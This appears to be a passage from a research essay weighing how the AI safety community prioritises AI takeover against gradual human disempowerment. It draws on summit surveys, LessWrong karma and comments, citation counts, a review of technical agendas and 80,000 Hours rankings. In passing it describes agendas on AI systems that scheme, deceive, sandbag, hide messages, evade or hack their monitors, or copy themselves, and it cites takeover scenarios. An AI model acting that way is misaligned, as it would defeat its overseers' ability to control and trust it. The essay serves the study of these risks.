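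This last result, −0.14, is close to "about the same", since a score of −1 would mean "less". The question was also about the next dollar or hour, and a researcher can think misaligned AI is the biggest risk and still answer "less" because so many people already work on it. One respondent explained that all the risks deserved far more support and that their answers reflected which ones seemed most neglected. The philosopher William MacAskill has estimated that the effective altruism and AI safety communities spend ten to a hundred times as much money and labour, adjusted for quality, on AI safety as on extreme concentration of human power. If he is even roughly right, a researcher can favour shifting some effort and still think AI takeover very likely.

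Kulveit, who commented on the results, guessed that attendees read the question differently, with some wanting more work on every risk and others assuming a fixed budget, where more work on one risk means less on another. That would make the average hard to interpret, but under either reading, attendees as a group preferred adding work on human takeover to adding work on AI takeover.

Opinion on misaligned AI also varied with when respondents expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the organisers defined as AI able to do more than 90 per cent of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. Respondents who gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2032 leaned towards more resources for misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards fewer. The median date was 2033, so the two groups were close in size, and a modest change in the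 guest list could have made the overall figure of −0.14 positive. One plausible explanation is that people who expect AGI later also expect researchers to solve more of the technical problem, which leaves the political problems as the pressing ones.

Respondents also favoured political work when they chose up to three sub-fields to receive significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy and relations between China and the United States were the most popular choices. Technical AI safety research came tenth of 14, with 15 per cent choosing it. Political work might help against gradual failure, but respondents could equally have wanted it to slow down AI development or to prevent a coup.

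### The missing option

Gradual disempowerment does not appear among the risks in the published summit results. The organisers report scores for AI-enabled human takeover, misaligned AI takeover and better futures, and respondents' comments refer to two more categories, AI-enabled bioterrorism and digital sentience. An attendee who thought gradual disempowerment was the most neglected risk had no obvious way to record that view. The survey therefore can't show whether the community's leaders favoured or rejected gradual disempowerment as a priority.

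How the survey bears on the comparison depends entirely on how power concentration is classified. If human takeover counts as a takeover account, the attendees wanted more work on takeovers by people and roughly the same amount on takeovers by AI. If it counts as gradual failure, they wanted a large shift towards gradual failure. The label "takeover" points to the first reading, but the example of a permanent authoritarian state fits either.

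MacAskill ran a second, smaller survey at the same summit. He reported it under Hutchinson's (2026) post *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, which describes a shift in longtermists' concern from extinction to outcomes such as extreme power concentration. He asked respondents to rank nine areas by where they would allocate one highly capable person who could work productively on anything. Concentration of human power came first and misaligned, power-seeking AI second. Governance after AGI tied for third with AI's effects on knowledge, coordination and decision-making. Biorisk, AI character, AI welfare and rights, trade with distant civilisations that no one can contact (acausal trade), and space governance followed.

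Only 16 people answered, and MacAskill warned that they were probably not typical. Gradual disempowerment was again not an option, but someone worried about it could have given high rankings to the two areas that tied for third, since both concern how society runs once AI does most of the work. Their joint third place is the closest either summit survey comes to measuring concern about gradual failure. It suggests respectable but not leading support, though someone mainly worried about fake news or the legal status of AI companies could have ranked the same areas just as highly.

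The summit's written memos had the same gap. According to the organisers, attendees broadly agreed that risks from aligned AI (AI that does what its operators want) might matter as much as alignment and deserved much more attention. Gradual disempowerment is one of these risks, but the organisers' examples were power concentration, authoritarian entrenchment and lock-in, in which some arrangement of society becomes permanent. The community's interest had widened beyond misaligned AI, but most of the new interest seems to have gone to the risk of human tyranny.

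### The dispute over who was sampled

Kulveit objected to how the organisers presented the results. He wrote that they had chosen invitees partly for agreeing with a set of views he associated with effective altruism, Constellation (an AI safety research centre in Berkeley) and Trajan House (an Oxford office building that has housed effective altruist organisations). He said high-status members of that group had then promoted the topic of AI-enabled human takeover in widely read memos, which the organisers put on the reading list. In his view, polling the same people and announcing that "leaders and key thinkers" agreed would mostly amplify existing voices. He guessed that the invitees represented perhaps 30 per cent of the thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

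Kulveit has a stake in this, since the survey left out the account he is best known for, but that doesn't make his objection wrong. The organiser who replied conceded part of it but thought some selection for shared beliefs was fair at a meeting about existential risk. The agenda did include talks on human takeover, some of the most popular memos emphasised it, and some people answered the survey after reading them.

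The organiser disputed how much this mattered. The organisers recommended certain memos at first but soon began ranking them by attendees' votes. Memos on the risks of aligned AI received many votes, while some of the original recommendations received fewer. Many attendees would have thought about the subject long before. The organiser also thought many had probably completed the survey before reading the memos or seeing the full agenda, but did not have complete data.

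The reply is a better answer to the objection about the reading list than to the one about the invitations. If most people answered before reading anything, the memos can't have changed the averages much, and the dates on the responses could show how many did. The votes on the memos are weaker evidence because the voters were people the organisers had invited. If the invitations favoured certain views, the votes would too.

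Another commenter, who shares Kulveit's general outlook, listed five groups that care about existential risk and do not fit the summit's main cluster:

- MIRI and people who share its views
- Pause AI, which campaigns to halt AI development
- academic machine-learning researchers
- people who study multi-agent and sociopolitical safety, where the commenter placed both Kulveit and themselves
- people around Anthropic, who tend to be more favourable to racing ahead

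An attendee estimated that about two and a half of the five groups were "decently" represented. The commenter thought it was a better test of diversity to ask whether the few leading critics from each group had attended than to count heads, and expected the summit to score neither very well nor very badly on that test. A large gathering also averages the opinions of people with very different degrees of influence, so it is a poor guide to what the field's leaders think.

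Correcting the sample would not necessarily raise the score for gradual failure. Including more people from the sociopolitical group would probably raise it, if the organisers offered gradual failure as an option. Including more people from MIRI, and probably from Pause AI, would raise the score for misaligned AI takeover. The clearest likely effect would be to reduce the lead of power concentration, because Kulveit says the invited group shares that view.

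The sample also leaves out other groups. A commenter pointed out that people who expect AGI to be distant rarely become AI safety leaders, and that researchers who study AI's present harms often call themselves AI ethicists and are unlikely to attend a summit on existential security. The organisers acknowledged that the attendees who consented to publication might not be representative of all attendees.

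*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a larger and broader study published in June 2026, separates the categories that the summit surveys left out. It is a Delphi study, in which experts typically answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. Its list has separate entries for the loss of human agency and autonomy, AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, the centralisation of power, and the economic and cultural devaluation of human effort. The last of these is close to the starting point of gradual disempowerment. In the breakdown of its 272 participants, 127 appear under loss of agency, 125 under AI with conflicting goals, 80 under centralisation of power and 51 under devaluation of effort. These counts are not ratings of the risks, but they indicate that the panel did not lean towards takeover. Nearly 45 per cent of the participants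 who gave an employer worked at universities, and 4 per cent at the companies building the most advanced AI.

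## How often is each kind of account cited and discussed?

Unlike surveys of researchers' beliefs, votes, comments and citations measure whether people responded to a text. LessWrong's records allow a fair comparison of votes only for 2021, when a gradual-failure post ranked highest. Over a longer period, takeover posts have drawn far more comments. Citations provide little evidence so far, because only one of the ten texts in the table below has a dated count.

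### Ten texts side by side

Besides Carlsmith's report and *AI 2027*, the table includes four widely read takeover posts from LessWrong:

- *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (March 2022), a short story by the pseudonymous essayist gwern
- *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (June 2022), Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone
- *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (July 2022), a long argument by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy
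- *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (February 2025), a scenario by a user called joshc

Most of the karma and comment counts come from two LessWrong lists of posts that users have tagged by topic. The figures for posts by gwern and joshc are from *AI Risk Concrete Stories* as of 30 May 2026, and the other LessWrong figures are from *Threat Models (AI)* as of 12 September 2026. "Not checked" means the figure may well exist but is missing from this comparison.

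| Text | Kind | Published | Citations | Karma | Comments | Reviews written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What failure looks like* | both | Mar 2019 | not checked | 471 | 56 | 2 |
| Critch's multipolar post | gradual | Mar 2021 | not checked | 300 | 65 | 1 |
| Carlsmith's report | takeover | Apr 2021 | not checked | not checked | not checked | not checked |
| gwern's story | takeover | Mar 2022 | not checked | 419 | 120 | 1 |
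| *AGI Ruin* | takeover | Jun 2022 | not checked | 1,034 | 716 | 3 |
| Cotra's post | takeover | Jul 2022 | not checked | 388 | 95 | 1 |
| Kasirzadeh's paper | gradual | 2024 | not checked | not checked | not checked | not checked |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | gradual | Jan 2025 | 49 (Mar 2026) | 45 on the EA Forum; LessWrong not checked | at least 23 | too recent |
| joshc's scenario | takeover | Feb 2025 | not checked | 426 | 142 | too recent |
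| *AI 2027* | takeover | Apr 2025 | not checked | not checked | not checked | too recent |

The last column counts the assessments that members wrote for LessWrong's annual Review. Placings in the Review's vote were not checked for any of the ten texts. Posts from 2025 could not have a final placing before the end of 2026, because the Review waits at least a year after a post is published.

Adding up the columns would exaggerate takeover's share, since the four takeover posts are in the table because they are popular. The figures are more useful for comparing individual texts.

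### Citations of *Gradual Disempowerment*

*Gradual Disempowerment* has 49 citations in the latest available count, which comes from the Longterm Wiki, a third-party reference site that stored its copy of the paper on 20 March 2026. Kulveit and colleagues submitted the paper 416 days earlier, on 28 January 2025, so the rate is about 43 citations a year. The true rate was higher if the wiki collected the count before it stored the copy. For example, if the paper had reached 49 citations by the end of 2025, the rate would be 53 a year.

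The count may also be too low because the paper exists under two titles. Kulveit and colleagues published a conference version in July 2025 with the same abstract as the long version, but an index that treats the two as separate works will divide the citations between them.

Whether 43 citations a year is a lot depends on how often similar texts are cited. The obvious comparison is Carlsmith's report, another long argument from inside the community that circulated without journal publication. Even with a citation total for the report, its yearly rate would depend on the starting date. Carlsmith made it public in April 2021 and put it on arXiv, the preprint server, in June 2022. By December 2026, a rate counted from the second date is about a quarter higher than one counted from the first. The fairest test would count only citations from the report's first 416 days, but nearly all of those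 days passed before it was on arXiv. *Gradual Disempowerment* was there from the beginning, which could partly explain any lead it had on that test.

The count is even less informative about quality. The Longterm Wiki labels 2 of the 49 citations "influential" and doesn't define the word. The figure may come from Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine that uses the same label for citations its software classifies as drawing substantially on the cited work. Tahamtan and Bornmann concluded that only a small percentage of citations are influential in general, so 2 in 49, or about 4 per cent, may not be unusually low.

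The 49 papers have not been checked to see how many build on the argument and how many only mention it in passing. It is also unclear how many come from AI safety researchers. This matters because the cited paper is about economies, states and culture, so researchers in other fields may cite it too. Checking all 49 would take perhaps a day.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al.) cites Christiano's 2019 post as making the case that sudden disempowerment is unlikely. A commenter on the Alignment Forum objected that the post includes a scenario of sudden disempowerment. In the commenter's reading, Christiano doubted that an AI would surprise its makers with a rapid leap in ability, but people could still suddenly lose control to machines that everyone already knew were powerful. The objection is right about Part II of the post, where a cascade of failures leaves influence-seeking systems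 in charge. In a citation count, though, the reference would look like any other, and someone sorting citations by topic would probably record it as support for a purely gradual account.

### Votes and comments

*What failure looks like* has 471 points, more than any other text in the table except *AGI Ruin*. Karma has inflated since 2019, so the same score would be less impressive on a 2025 post. The score is still a poor measure of interest in gradual failure, because readers could have voted for either half of the post.

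Critch's post is a better test because it is entirely about gradual failure. Of the 12 posts from 2021 on LessWrong's threat-models list, it has the most points (300) and the most comments (65). Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, from a week later, is second with 263 points, and the third has 129. The two posts from that year with "takeover scenarios" in their titles have 79 and 32 points. Both are analyses rather than stories, which may have lowered their scores, but there is no sign here that forum readers in 2021 were neglecting gradual accounts.

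Between March and July 2022, gwern, Yudkowsky and Cotra published three of the takeover texts in the table. Neither list has a 2022 post whose title refers to gradual failure. Takeover accounts may have led on the forums since then partly because readers had fewer gradual-failure posts to vote for.

Takeover's lead is much larger in comments. *AGI Ruin* has 716, while the other six posts with a figure in the table have 501 combined. The pattern holds without this outlier. *What failure looks like* has 12 comments per 100 karma and Critch's post has 22, compared with 24 for Cotra's post, 29 for gwern's, 33 for joshc's and 69 for *AGI Ruin*. A high ratio often means that readers were arguing with a post as well as approving of it. With only six posts, the gap between Critch's and Cotra's is too small to mean much, and the format of the posts could explain the other differences, since readers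 may reply to each item in a numbered list of lethal problems.

Short, dated stories may also favour takeover accounts. The *AI Risk Concrete Stories* list on LessWrong collects narratives meant to make abstract risks tangible. Five of its 48 titles mention a takeover, including that of a post by the head of an AI company. Judging by the titles, Critch's post and a 2020 clarification of *What failure looks like* are the only two about gradual failure. Neither *Gradual Disempowerment* nor *AI 2027* is on the list, although two posts criticising *AI 2027* are. Volunteers add posts to the list by tagging them, so a text's absence shows little about its popularity.

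Most comments arrive early. On the same LessWrong list in September 2025, joshc's scenario had 139 comments seven months after publication, and it gained only three more by the following May. Critch's thread stayed at 65 comments throughout. Karma changed a little more. Critch's post rose from 285 points to 288 over those eight months and then to 300 by September 2026, while another old post on both lists, *Scale Was All We Needed, At First*, gained one point over that summer. People may have been rediscovering Critch's post, but one strong vote from a very senior member could account for the whole 12-point rise.

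Long-running discussions tend to continue in new posts. Christiano's 2019 post led Ben Pace to write a summary of the debate about it in July 2020 (84 points), and Sam Clarke, who later ran the survey of risk scenarios, to write the clarification two months later (97 points). In February 2024, nearly five years after the original, another user argued that what Christiano described was not an existential risk, in a post that got 15 points and 12 comments.

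### The first reactions to *Gradual Disempowerment*

Kulveit and colleagues announced their paper on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the EA Forum. The EA Forum post has 45 points and 4 comments. The Alignment Forum shows 23 comments, but the full total is probably higher because it displays only part of the LessWrong discussion. The joshc scenario, which came out ten days after the paper, has 142 comments. The paper almost certainly drew fewer, although several of its comments are long and careful.

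The comment at the top of the discussion accepts the paper's premise. Its writer thought it probably true that society serves human interests partly because it needs human labour and thought. But the writer expected power to end up with a few humans, or with AI systems that are misaligned in the ordinary sense, and wanted a follow-up paper on power concentration. Complete disempowerment looked unlikely to this reader so long as three conditions held:

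- AI systems are honest enough that their makers can easily stop them from lying outright or tampering with measurements.
- No powerful society gives AI systems strong property rights before it is confident that they share human values.
- Nobody starts a war that could destroy humanity.

One of the paper's authors replied that serious disempowerment could happen without any of these conditions fully breaking down, though the author expected the second to weaken first. On this view, competition causes much of the damage. If a chief executive notices that the company is doing something harmful to keep up with its rivals, ending the practice everywhere is much harder than closing one department.

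The critic wasn't persuaded. Companies today return their profits to shareholders, so AI-run companies should make shareholders rich, and the critic couldn't see how shareholders would lose their purchasing power. The critic asked for a simple story, even a caricature, in which every step is plausible and power ends up with AI systems rather than with shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians. This is a fair request, and *Gradual Disempowerment* doesn't meet it. Critch's production web comes closer, but the critic could attribute it to ordinary misalignment, which was already a worry.

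The same author also conceded that the paper contains little about how gradual disempowerment relates to takeover, and that much of the author's interest in gradual disempowerment came from thinking it makes a takeover more likely. This matters for sorting texts into kinds because a reader who takes the paper that way could cite it in work on either risk.

Another commenter doubted that the danger would remain if AI systems reliably did what their designers intended and were no more expensive as a result. The comment got enough upvotes that someone complained it was "just some opinions without arguments" from a person who hadn't read the paper in detail. The commenter agreed and downvoted their own comment. In this small example, karma seems to have measured how much readers already agreed with a briefly stated view, and some of them may not have read the paper either.

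In the more substantial argument that followed, one co-author granted that an AI truly aligned with its user might find a way out of harmful competition, but thought this depended on how hard it is to coordinate. If coordination is easy, people might be fine, but otherwise they could knowingly end up in that competition anyway. The co-author imagined a government whose factions fight over the instructions for its one superhuman AI, which ends up serving the growth of a particular power structure while everyone else becomes permanently marginal. The commenter replied that coordination might not be needed, because people could keep roughly their initial share of influence if every owner of capital had a cheap and faithful AI representative.

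A third participant was undecided. They were hopeful because people don't want bad outcomes and a good AI adviser would tell them how to avoid one, but they worried that people often ignore good advice. Hugo Chávez could have asked the world's best economists about price controls, and they would have told him the controls would be bad for Venezuela. It is hard to see why a leader like that would listen to an AI.

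Not everyone in the discussion rated gradual failure below takeover. One participant gave about 40 per cent to something in the region of gradual disempowerment, extreme power concentration and the loss of democracy, and about 10 per cent to a direct takeover by scheming AI after precautions. Because the 40 per cent also covers power concentration, that person gave gradual disempowerment itself at most that much.

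On the EA Forum, the main objection was moral. One commenter asked whether a peaceful loss of relative power would be bad at all, since aristocrats lost influence during the industrial revolution without necessarily becoming worse off, and most other people gained. The commenter suggested that humans could live on their property and investments as retirees do, protected by law, and that AI systems might have interests that deserve respect. Another commenter asked whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up a legal system that kept humans out of their habitats. The retiree analogy depends on courts and police that answer to people, which are among the institutions Kulveit and colleagues expect to drift.

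### Mowshowitz's review

The warmest response came from Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long-running newsletter about AI. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz (2025) expressed "violent agreement" with the paper and thought its case was stronger than presented. He divides the problem into two phases. People first have to align AI systems and prevent catastrophic misuse. They then have to keep control of the future even though AI outperforms them at nearly everything, and he thinks gradual loss of control is the default outcome. He had been trying to make this case for some time "with little success" and hoped a formal paper would do better.

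He still disagreed about some of the mechanisms. He didn't think the link between taxes and representation was crucial, and put more weight on ordinary people's power to rebel or stop working, which disappears once nobody needs their work. He was also unimpressed by the proposed remedies. A person overseeing an AI's decisions can't do much good if they don't understand them and know that objecting will get them replaced. And if countries can't agree to pause AI development, he saw little chance of their agreeing to limit its use, which he thought much harder.

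The economist Tyler Cowen had responded to the paper respectfully but without agreeing. Mowshowitz thought Cowen had misread it by assuming that humans will own and therefore control every AI, and that the danger must come from AI systems coordinating against people. In the world the paper describes, AI systems don't coordinate against people. To answer the point about ownership, Mowshowitz proposed adding a seventh claim to the paper's six, that people will increasingly set AI systems to act on their own because it is more efficient, and that those who refuse will lose to those who don't.

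The argument depends heavily on that seventh claim. It supplies the missing step the LessWrong critic asked about, since shareholders keep their power as long as the companies they own still answer to them. Mowshowitz supported the claim with an argument from competition and a suggestion to look at the history of slavery, and it remains the part of the case a sceptic has most reason to question.

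The LessWrong comments on Mowshowitz's review were mixed. One reader was glad to have a great paper to point to, but thought human disempowerment would be acceptable if a better and smarter system took over. Another called disempowerment a real problem but "not really an existential threat by itself".

### After the first months

Discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* continued well after the first wave of comments. In July 2025, *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, 2025) described "a small but growing literature" on the subject. The post summarises a project at MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. The project's mentors were Duvenaud, Douglas, David Krueger and Kulveit, who wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* with two others. The post reached a podcast feed reserved for LessWrong posts with at least 30 karma, so readers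 noticed it, but its karma was far below the scores in the table.

The paper by Kulveit and colleagues also drew criticism, most fully in Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), and others have tried to gather related work. *A gradual disempowerment reading list* includes the paper alongside *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine on why powerful actors might stop investing in people, and an article by J. Krook in the journal *AI & Society* on the loss of human autonomy. It also includes a 1995 paper by Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris on how automation can leave human operators "out of the loop". Whoever compiled the list evidently sees these works as one subject, but inclusion doesn't show that a work drew on Kulveit and colleagues.

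The clearest empirical follow-up is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026), which examined patterns of disempowerment in how people use language models in practice. It applies the idea to individual conversations, which researchers can observe today, rather than to economies and states. Disempowerment in conversations is far from disempowerment across a society, because a person who relies too heavily on a chatbot may still vote, strike and earn a wage. Two of the paper's four authors, Douglas and Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, so the study is better evidence that the original group has kept working on the idea than that the idea has spread.

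There is less evidence of wider uptake. On the EA Forum, *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* (2026) treats Christiano's 2019 post and the 2025 paper as one line of thought, and raises the concern that human dependence on AI could develop quickly and become hard to undo. Another writer on the forum learned about gradual disempowerment in an introductory course on AGI strategy and began to wonder whether patterns from a study of their own workplace were early, small-scale signs of it.

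## Which of the two do research agendas and career advice cover?

Technical AI safety has many research agendas for catching AI systems that deceive or escape their makers, but very few on the slow erosion of human influence. Most agendas are not specific to either. The fullest list of agendas leaves out policy and strategy, which probably include much of the work on gradual failure, so it misses an unknown amount of that work. In contrast, 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do a lot of good, ranks power concentration almost level with takeover and lists gradual disempowerment as an emerging problem.

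### How the reviewers compiled their list

The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* covers work from 30 November 2024 to 30 November 2025. Its reviewers collected every arXiv paper with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract, all papers by about 120 safety researchers, all Alignment Forum posts, LessWrong posts about AI, and links from newsletters and conference pages. According to the *Methodology* page, a language model then filtered more than 3,000 links and assigned them to topics. The model's omissions were systematic, so the team rechecked the results by hand. Ten friends in the field read the draft, and the reviewers asked 50 technical researchers to check the parts they knew best.

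The search terms probably favour takeover accounts. An economist's paper on wages and taxes after automation may never use the words "AI alignment" or "AI safety". It would be included only if its author was one of the 120 or one of the newsletters had linked to it.

For most agendas the reviewers also estimated how many people work on them full time. The ranges are wide (5 to 50 people for one agenda), and the same person can appear under several agendas.

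### The count

The review has 74 agendas, not counting the entries for companies. These agendas can be sorted by stated aim, as donors sort aid projects under the OECD's system.

Thirteen agendas aim to catch, contain or correct AI that deceives people, escapes or seeks power. The clearest case is AI control, in which researchers assume a model is already trying to sabotage its overseers and look for ways to get useful work out of it anyway. Four others try to expose what a model is hiding, by reading its written reasoning, extracting knowledge it does not report, detecting lies, or watching for dangerous concepts in its internal activity. Two concern corrigibility, meaning an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. The remaining six test whether a model can tell when it is being evaluated, hide messages in its output, deceive people, scheme, underperform on purpose or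 copy itself.

Only one agenda, which the reviewers call "Aligning what?", is clearly about the processes behind gradual failure. People working on it ask how to align markets, cultures and AI-assisted institutions, as well as individual models, with human interests. The review lists Critch and Kulveit among them. The same part of the review, "Multi-agent first", has five more agendas. Two concern interactions among many AI systems, and three concern whose values AI should follow and how to work those values out. All five might help against gradual failure, but most of the people working on them would probably describe their aims differently.

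| Group | Agendas | Estimated full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 13 | 208–650 |
| Gradual failure | 1 | 5–10 |
| Other "Multi-agent first" agendas | 5 | 35–55 |
| All other agendas | 55 | at least 1,390 |

The staff figures are sums of the reviewers' ranges, so they count anyone who works on two agendas twice. The lower ends add up to more than 1,600 people, while *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), a post on the EA Forum, puts the whole technical field at about 600 full-time staff. Part of the gap may arise because the reviewers count more than 500 people at AI companies for their work adjusting the behaviour of ordinary products. The ratio between the groups is therefore more informative than any of the totals.

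Most of the 55 other agendas aim to understand models or to make them behave as their developers intend. This work is useful against takeover and might also help people manage a slower loss of influence. A few agendas, such as tests of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, have little to do with either problem. Treating all 55 as shared between the two accounts would put the gradual share anywhere between 1 and 82 per cent, a range too wide to be useful.

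Of the 19 agendas in the first three rows, between 5 and 32 per cent cover gradual failure if the five multi-agent agendas count as shared between the two accounts. The gradual share of staff is lower, at 2 to 16 per cent using the bottom of each staffing range and 1 to 9 per cent using the top. Even 32 per cent is a little below the 36 per cent that researchers' credences in 2020 would imply if effort on each risk did equal good relative to the size of the risk.

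Another person could sort the agendas differently. Sparse coding, which breaks a model's internal activity into interpretable parts, has 50 to 100 people working on it, and its stated route to safety is finding deception. Counting it as a takeover agenda, along with a few others that mention deception or self-replication in passing, would widen takeover's lead. The reviewers filed *Gradual Disempowerment* under "Aligned to who?", an agenda mainly about the variety of human values. Counting that agenda as gradual would raise the number of gradual agendas from one to two.

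The titles of individual papers and posts show the same pattern. In the review, two titles contain the phrase "gradual disempowerment" and at least eight contain the word "scheming". One of the two is the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. The other, by Been Kim and colleagues, proposes a kind of interpretability research (the study of how models work inside) as a strategy against gradual disempowerment.

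The biggest uncertainty is non-technical work, which the reviewers did not set out to cover. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that about 500 people work full time on non-technical AI safety, nearly half of the field. If one in ten of them studied gradual failure, that would be 50 people, about as many as in the whole "Multi-agent first" part of the review. Nobody appears to have counted how many do, so the figures above support a conclusion only about technical research.

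### Categories that suit takeover

The reviewers also guessed which alignment problems each agenda would help to solve if it succeeded. The problems come from a list that the researcher David Dalrymple (known online as davidad) published in August 2023. Shallow Review's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) counts the agendas for each of its 13 entries. The most common problem is that an AI's goals may fail to carry over to new situations (29 agendas), followed by the danger that a superintelligence could fool human supervisors (26), the difficulty of specifying human values (24) and the danger that a superintelligence could hack the software that monitors it (13).

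None of the 13 problems is about economic or political change eroding human influence. The closest is probably "fair, sane pivotal processes", which is about developing advanced AI fairly and without concentrating power inappropriately. All four agendas with that tag are in the "Multi-agent first" part of the review, including "Aligning what?". Another entry mentions competitive pressure, but the risk it describes is that someone will deploy an unsafe superintelligence before others have solved the safety problems.

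Dalrymple wrote the list 17 months before *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared. That only partly explains the gap, because Christiano's post was already more than four years old when Dalrymple wrote the list, and Critch's was more than two.

A second scale rates each agenda by how difficult it assumes alignment will be. In the optimistic case, a model's written reasoning accurately reflects what it is doing, and its goals are short-term. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control even then. Work on this problem has no natural place on the scale, because the risk remains even if AI systems are easy to align.

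### Why laboratories and institutes leave gradual failure out

Google DeepMind names something close to gradual failure as a risk and then explains why its plan does not cover it. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, divide the ways AI could severely harm humanity into four areas:

- misuse, in which a person uses AI to cause harm
- misalignment, in which an AI knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend
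- mistakes, in which an AI causes harm without realising it
- structural risks, which nobody could have prevented simply by changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment or safety controls

The last definition fits Critch's production web almost exactly, and Shah and colleagues evidently knew the idea well. In a footnote, they say that most harms from failures of "multi-multi alignment", a term from earlier work by Critch and David Krueger, would count as structural. Krueger later co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. Allan Dafoe, a co-author of the DeepMind paper, is one of the two scholars from whom Critch took the phrase "structural risk".

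*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* excludes both mistakes and structural risks, but for different reasons. According to the paper, testing and other ordinary engineering practices should make severe harm from mistakes much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment. The paper does not say that structural risks are unlikely, but leaves them out because the category is much bigger, each risk often needs its own approach, and an AI developer would find it hard to do much without new norms or institutions.

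This is a reasonable way to limit one company's technical plan, since DeepMind can't write tax law or reform a parliament. It is a weaker reason for the whole field to set the subject aside, because if every developer leaves structural risks to someone else, the work depends on governments and universities choosing to do it. Developers also have some influence over these risks, for example when they decide whether to build AI that replaces workers or AI that works alongside them.

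Shah and colleagues add that their technical work will help with structural risks indirectly. If developers learn to train a model towards any target, governments can regulate models with loosely worded rules and expect the models to follow them. That would be useful as long as governments still serve their citizens, but Kulveit and colleagues expect them to do so less.

MIRI's 2025 governance agenda is about what states should do, so it could have included gradual failure more easily. It names four sources of catastrophe: failure to control powerful AI, misuse by rogue actors, war between great powers, and authoritarian lock-in. The fourth concerns the concentration of power, and the agenda's main list has no entry for a gradual loss of influence without a tyrant. The agenda also sets out four possible political responses to advanced AI. MIRI favours the one in which countries build the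 means to restrict dangerous AI and later agree to halt its development. The others are an American national project, a light-touch approach like today's, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects. An international halt would also delay gradual disempowerment, so MIRI's preferred policy partly addresses a risk that its main list omits.

Carlsmith made a narrower exclusion when he placed gradual disempowerment outside the scope of a talk on giving AI systems safe motivations. That choice is easy to defend, since Kulveit and colleagues describe a danger that remains even when AI systems have no bad motives.

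### What exists on the gradual side

A few months after *Gradual Disempowerment* came out, its co-author Raymond Douglas posted a list of research projects on the problem to LessWrong. Of its twelve headings, four are conceptual, three are social science and five are technical or mathematical. A review limited to technical work would therefore miss more than half of the headings, even if people had taken up every project on the list.

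Some of the projects are historical. Douglas wanted to know how power moved during Japan's Meiji Restoration, how the British aristocracy declined without much bloodshed, and why Norway has oil wealth but does not behave like other oil states. Another project is to find indicators of shrinking human influence that governments would understand and could not easily game. Douglas said this was the project he most wished he could do himself, though he was not working on it. For technical work, he suggested simulating groups of hundreds of AI agents to see how ideas spread among them and whether they can escape a stable but bad situation.

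He also wanted people to work out how gradual disempowerment would interact with other AI risks, because a remedy for one can worsen another. His example is a government that merges its country's AI companies into a single national laboratory. That would probably reduce racing between companies, and so the risk of misalignment, but it might also make a coup easier and weaken citizens relative to the state.

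Douglas, who co-wrote the paper, thought a motivated, clever undergraduate could make useful progress on many of the projects in 10 to 20 hours. He promised comments to the first ten people who sent him a one-page plan, and according to an edit to the post, seven had done so. Others may have started work without telling him, but the unclaimed places suggest that few people were ready to begin.

One exchange under the post shows why gradual disempowerment is hard to turn into a research agenda. Douglas had suggested building AI that complements people, with tests that score a person and an AI working together. A commenter asked how this would help, since full automation would arrive soon anyway. Douglas replied that the period in which a person with AI outperforms AI alone is especially valuable and so worth extending. The commenter expected any delay to be slight, because making AI more useful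 to people would also attract more investment in AI generally. They also admitted they could not hold in their head a version of gradual disempowerment that both made sense and matched the paper. Douglas conceded that he found the effect on investment hard to judge.

Douglas thought readers often misunderstood the paper as being only about competition. Such readers may conclude that a world government able to regulate competition would solve the problem. Douglas's counterexamples include drugs, which can make people self-destructive without giving anyone a competitive advantage.

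A small group of organisations supports this work. The 80,000 Hours profile of gradual disempowerment suggests four where people might do relevant research: the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, which led the original paper; the Oxford research group Forethought; the think tank Rethink Priorities; and Coefficient Giving. Members of the original group also ran a workshop in Vancouver in July 2025 on what a stable society might look like after AGI. The *Shallow review* lists Workshop Labs, which it links to Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine of *The Intelligence Curse*, among active organisations with no public technical output that year.

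No published figure gives the number of people who work on gradual disempowerment. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, and that tens work on each of many other AI risks. The 40 to 65 people in the "Multi-agent first" part of the review include many who study other topics, such as bargaining between AI agents. A few dozen is therefore a fair guess for gradual disempowerment, though the true figure could be twice that if many people in policy and academic social science work on it.

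### What career advice recommends

80,000 Hours tries to steer people into particular fields, and it aims for most of those who use its career advice to work on one of its top problems. It ranks problems by their size, how neglected they are and how readily people can solve them. Coefficient Giving is its largest funder, so its ranking is not fully independent of the grant-makers' views.

80,000 Hours revised its problem ranking in June 2025 (*Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems*, 2025). It had ranked risks from AI first since 2016, but its main article on them was mostly about AI systems whose goals conflict with human interests. The revision added AI-enabled power grabs near the top. 80,000 Hours had previously covered a similar topic, "stable totalitarianism", as an emerging problem. It had already written about gradual disempowerment too, but left that among the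 emerging problems.

| Problem | Place in the ranking | Estimate of people working on it |
|---|---|---|
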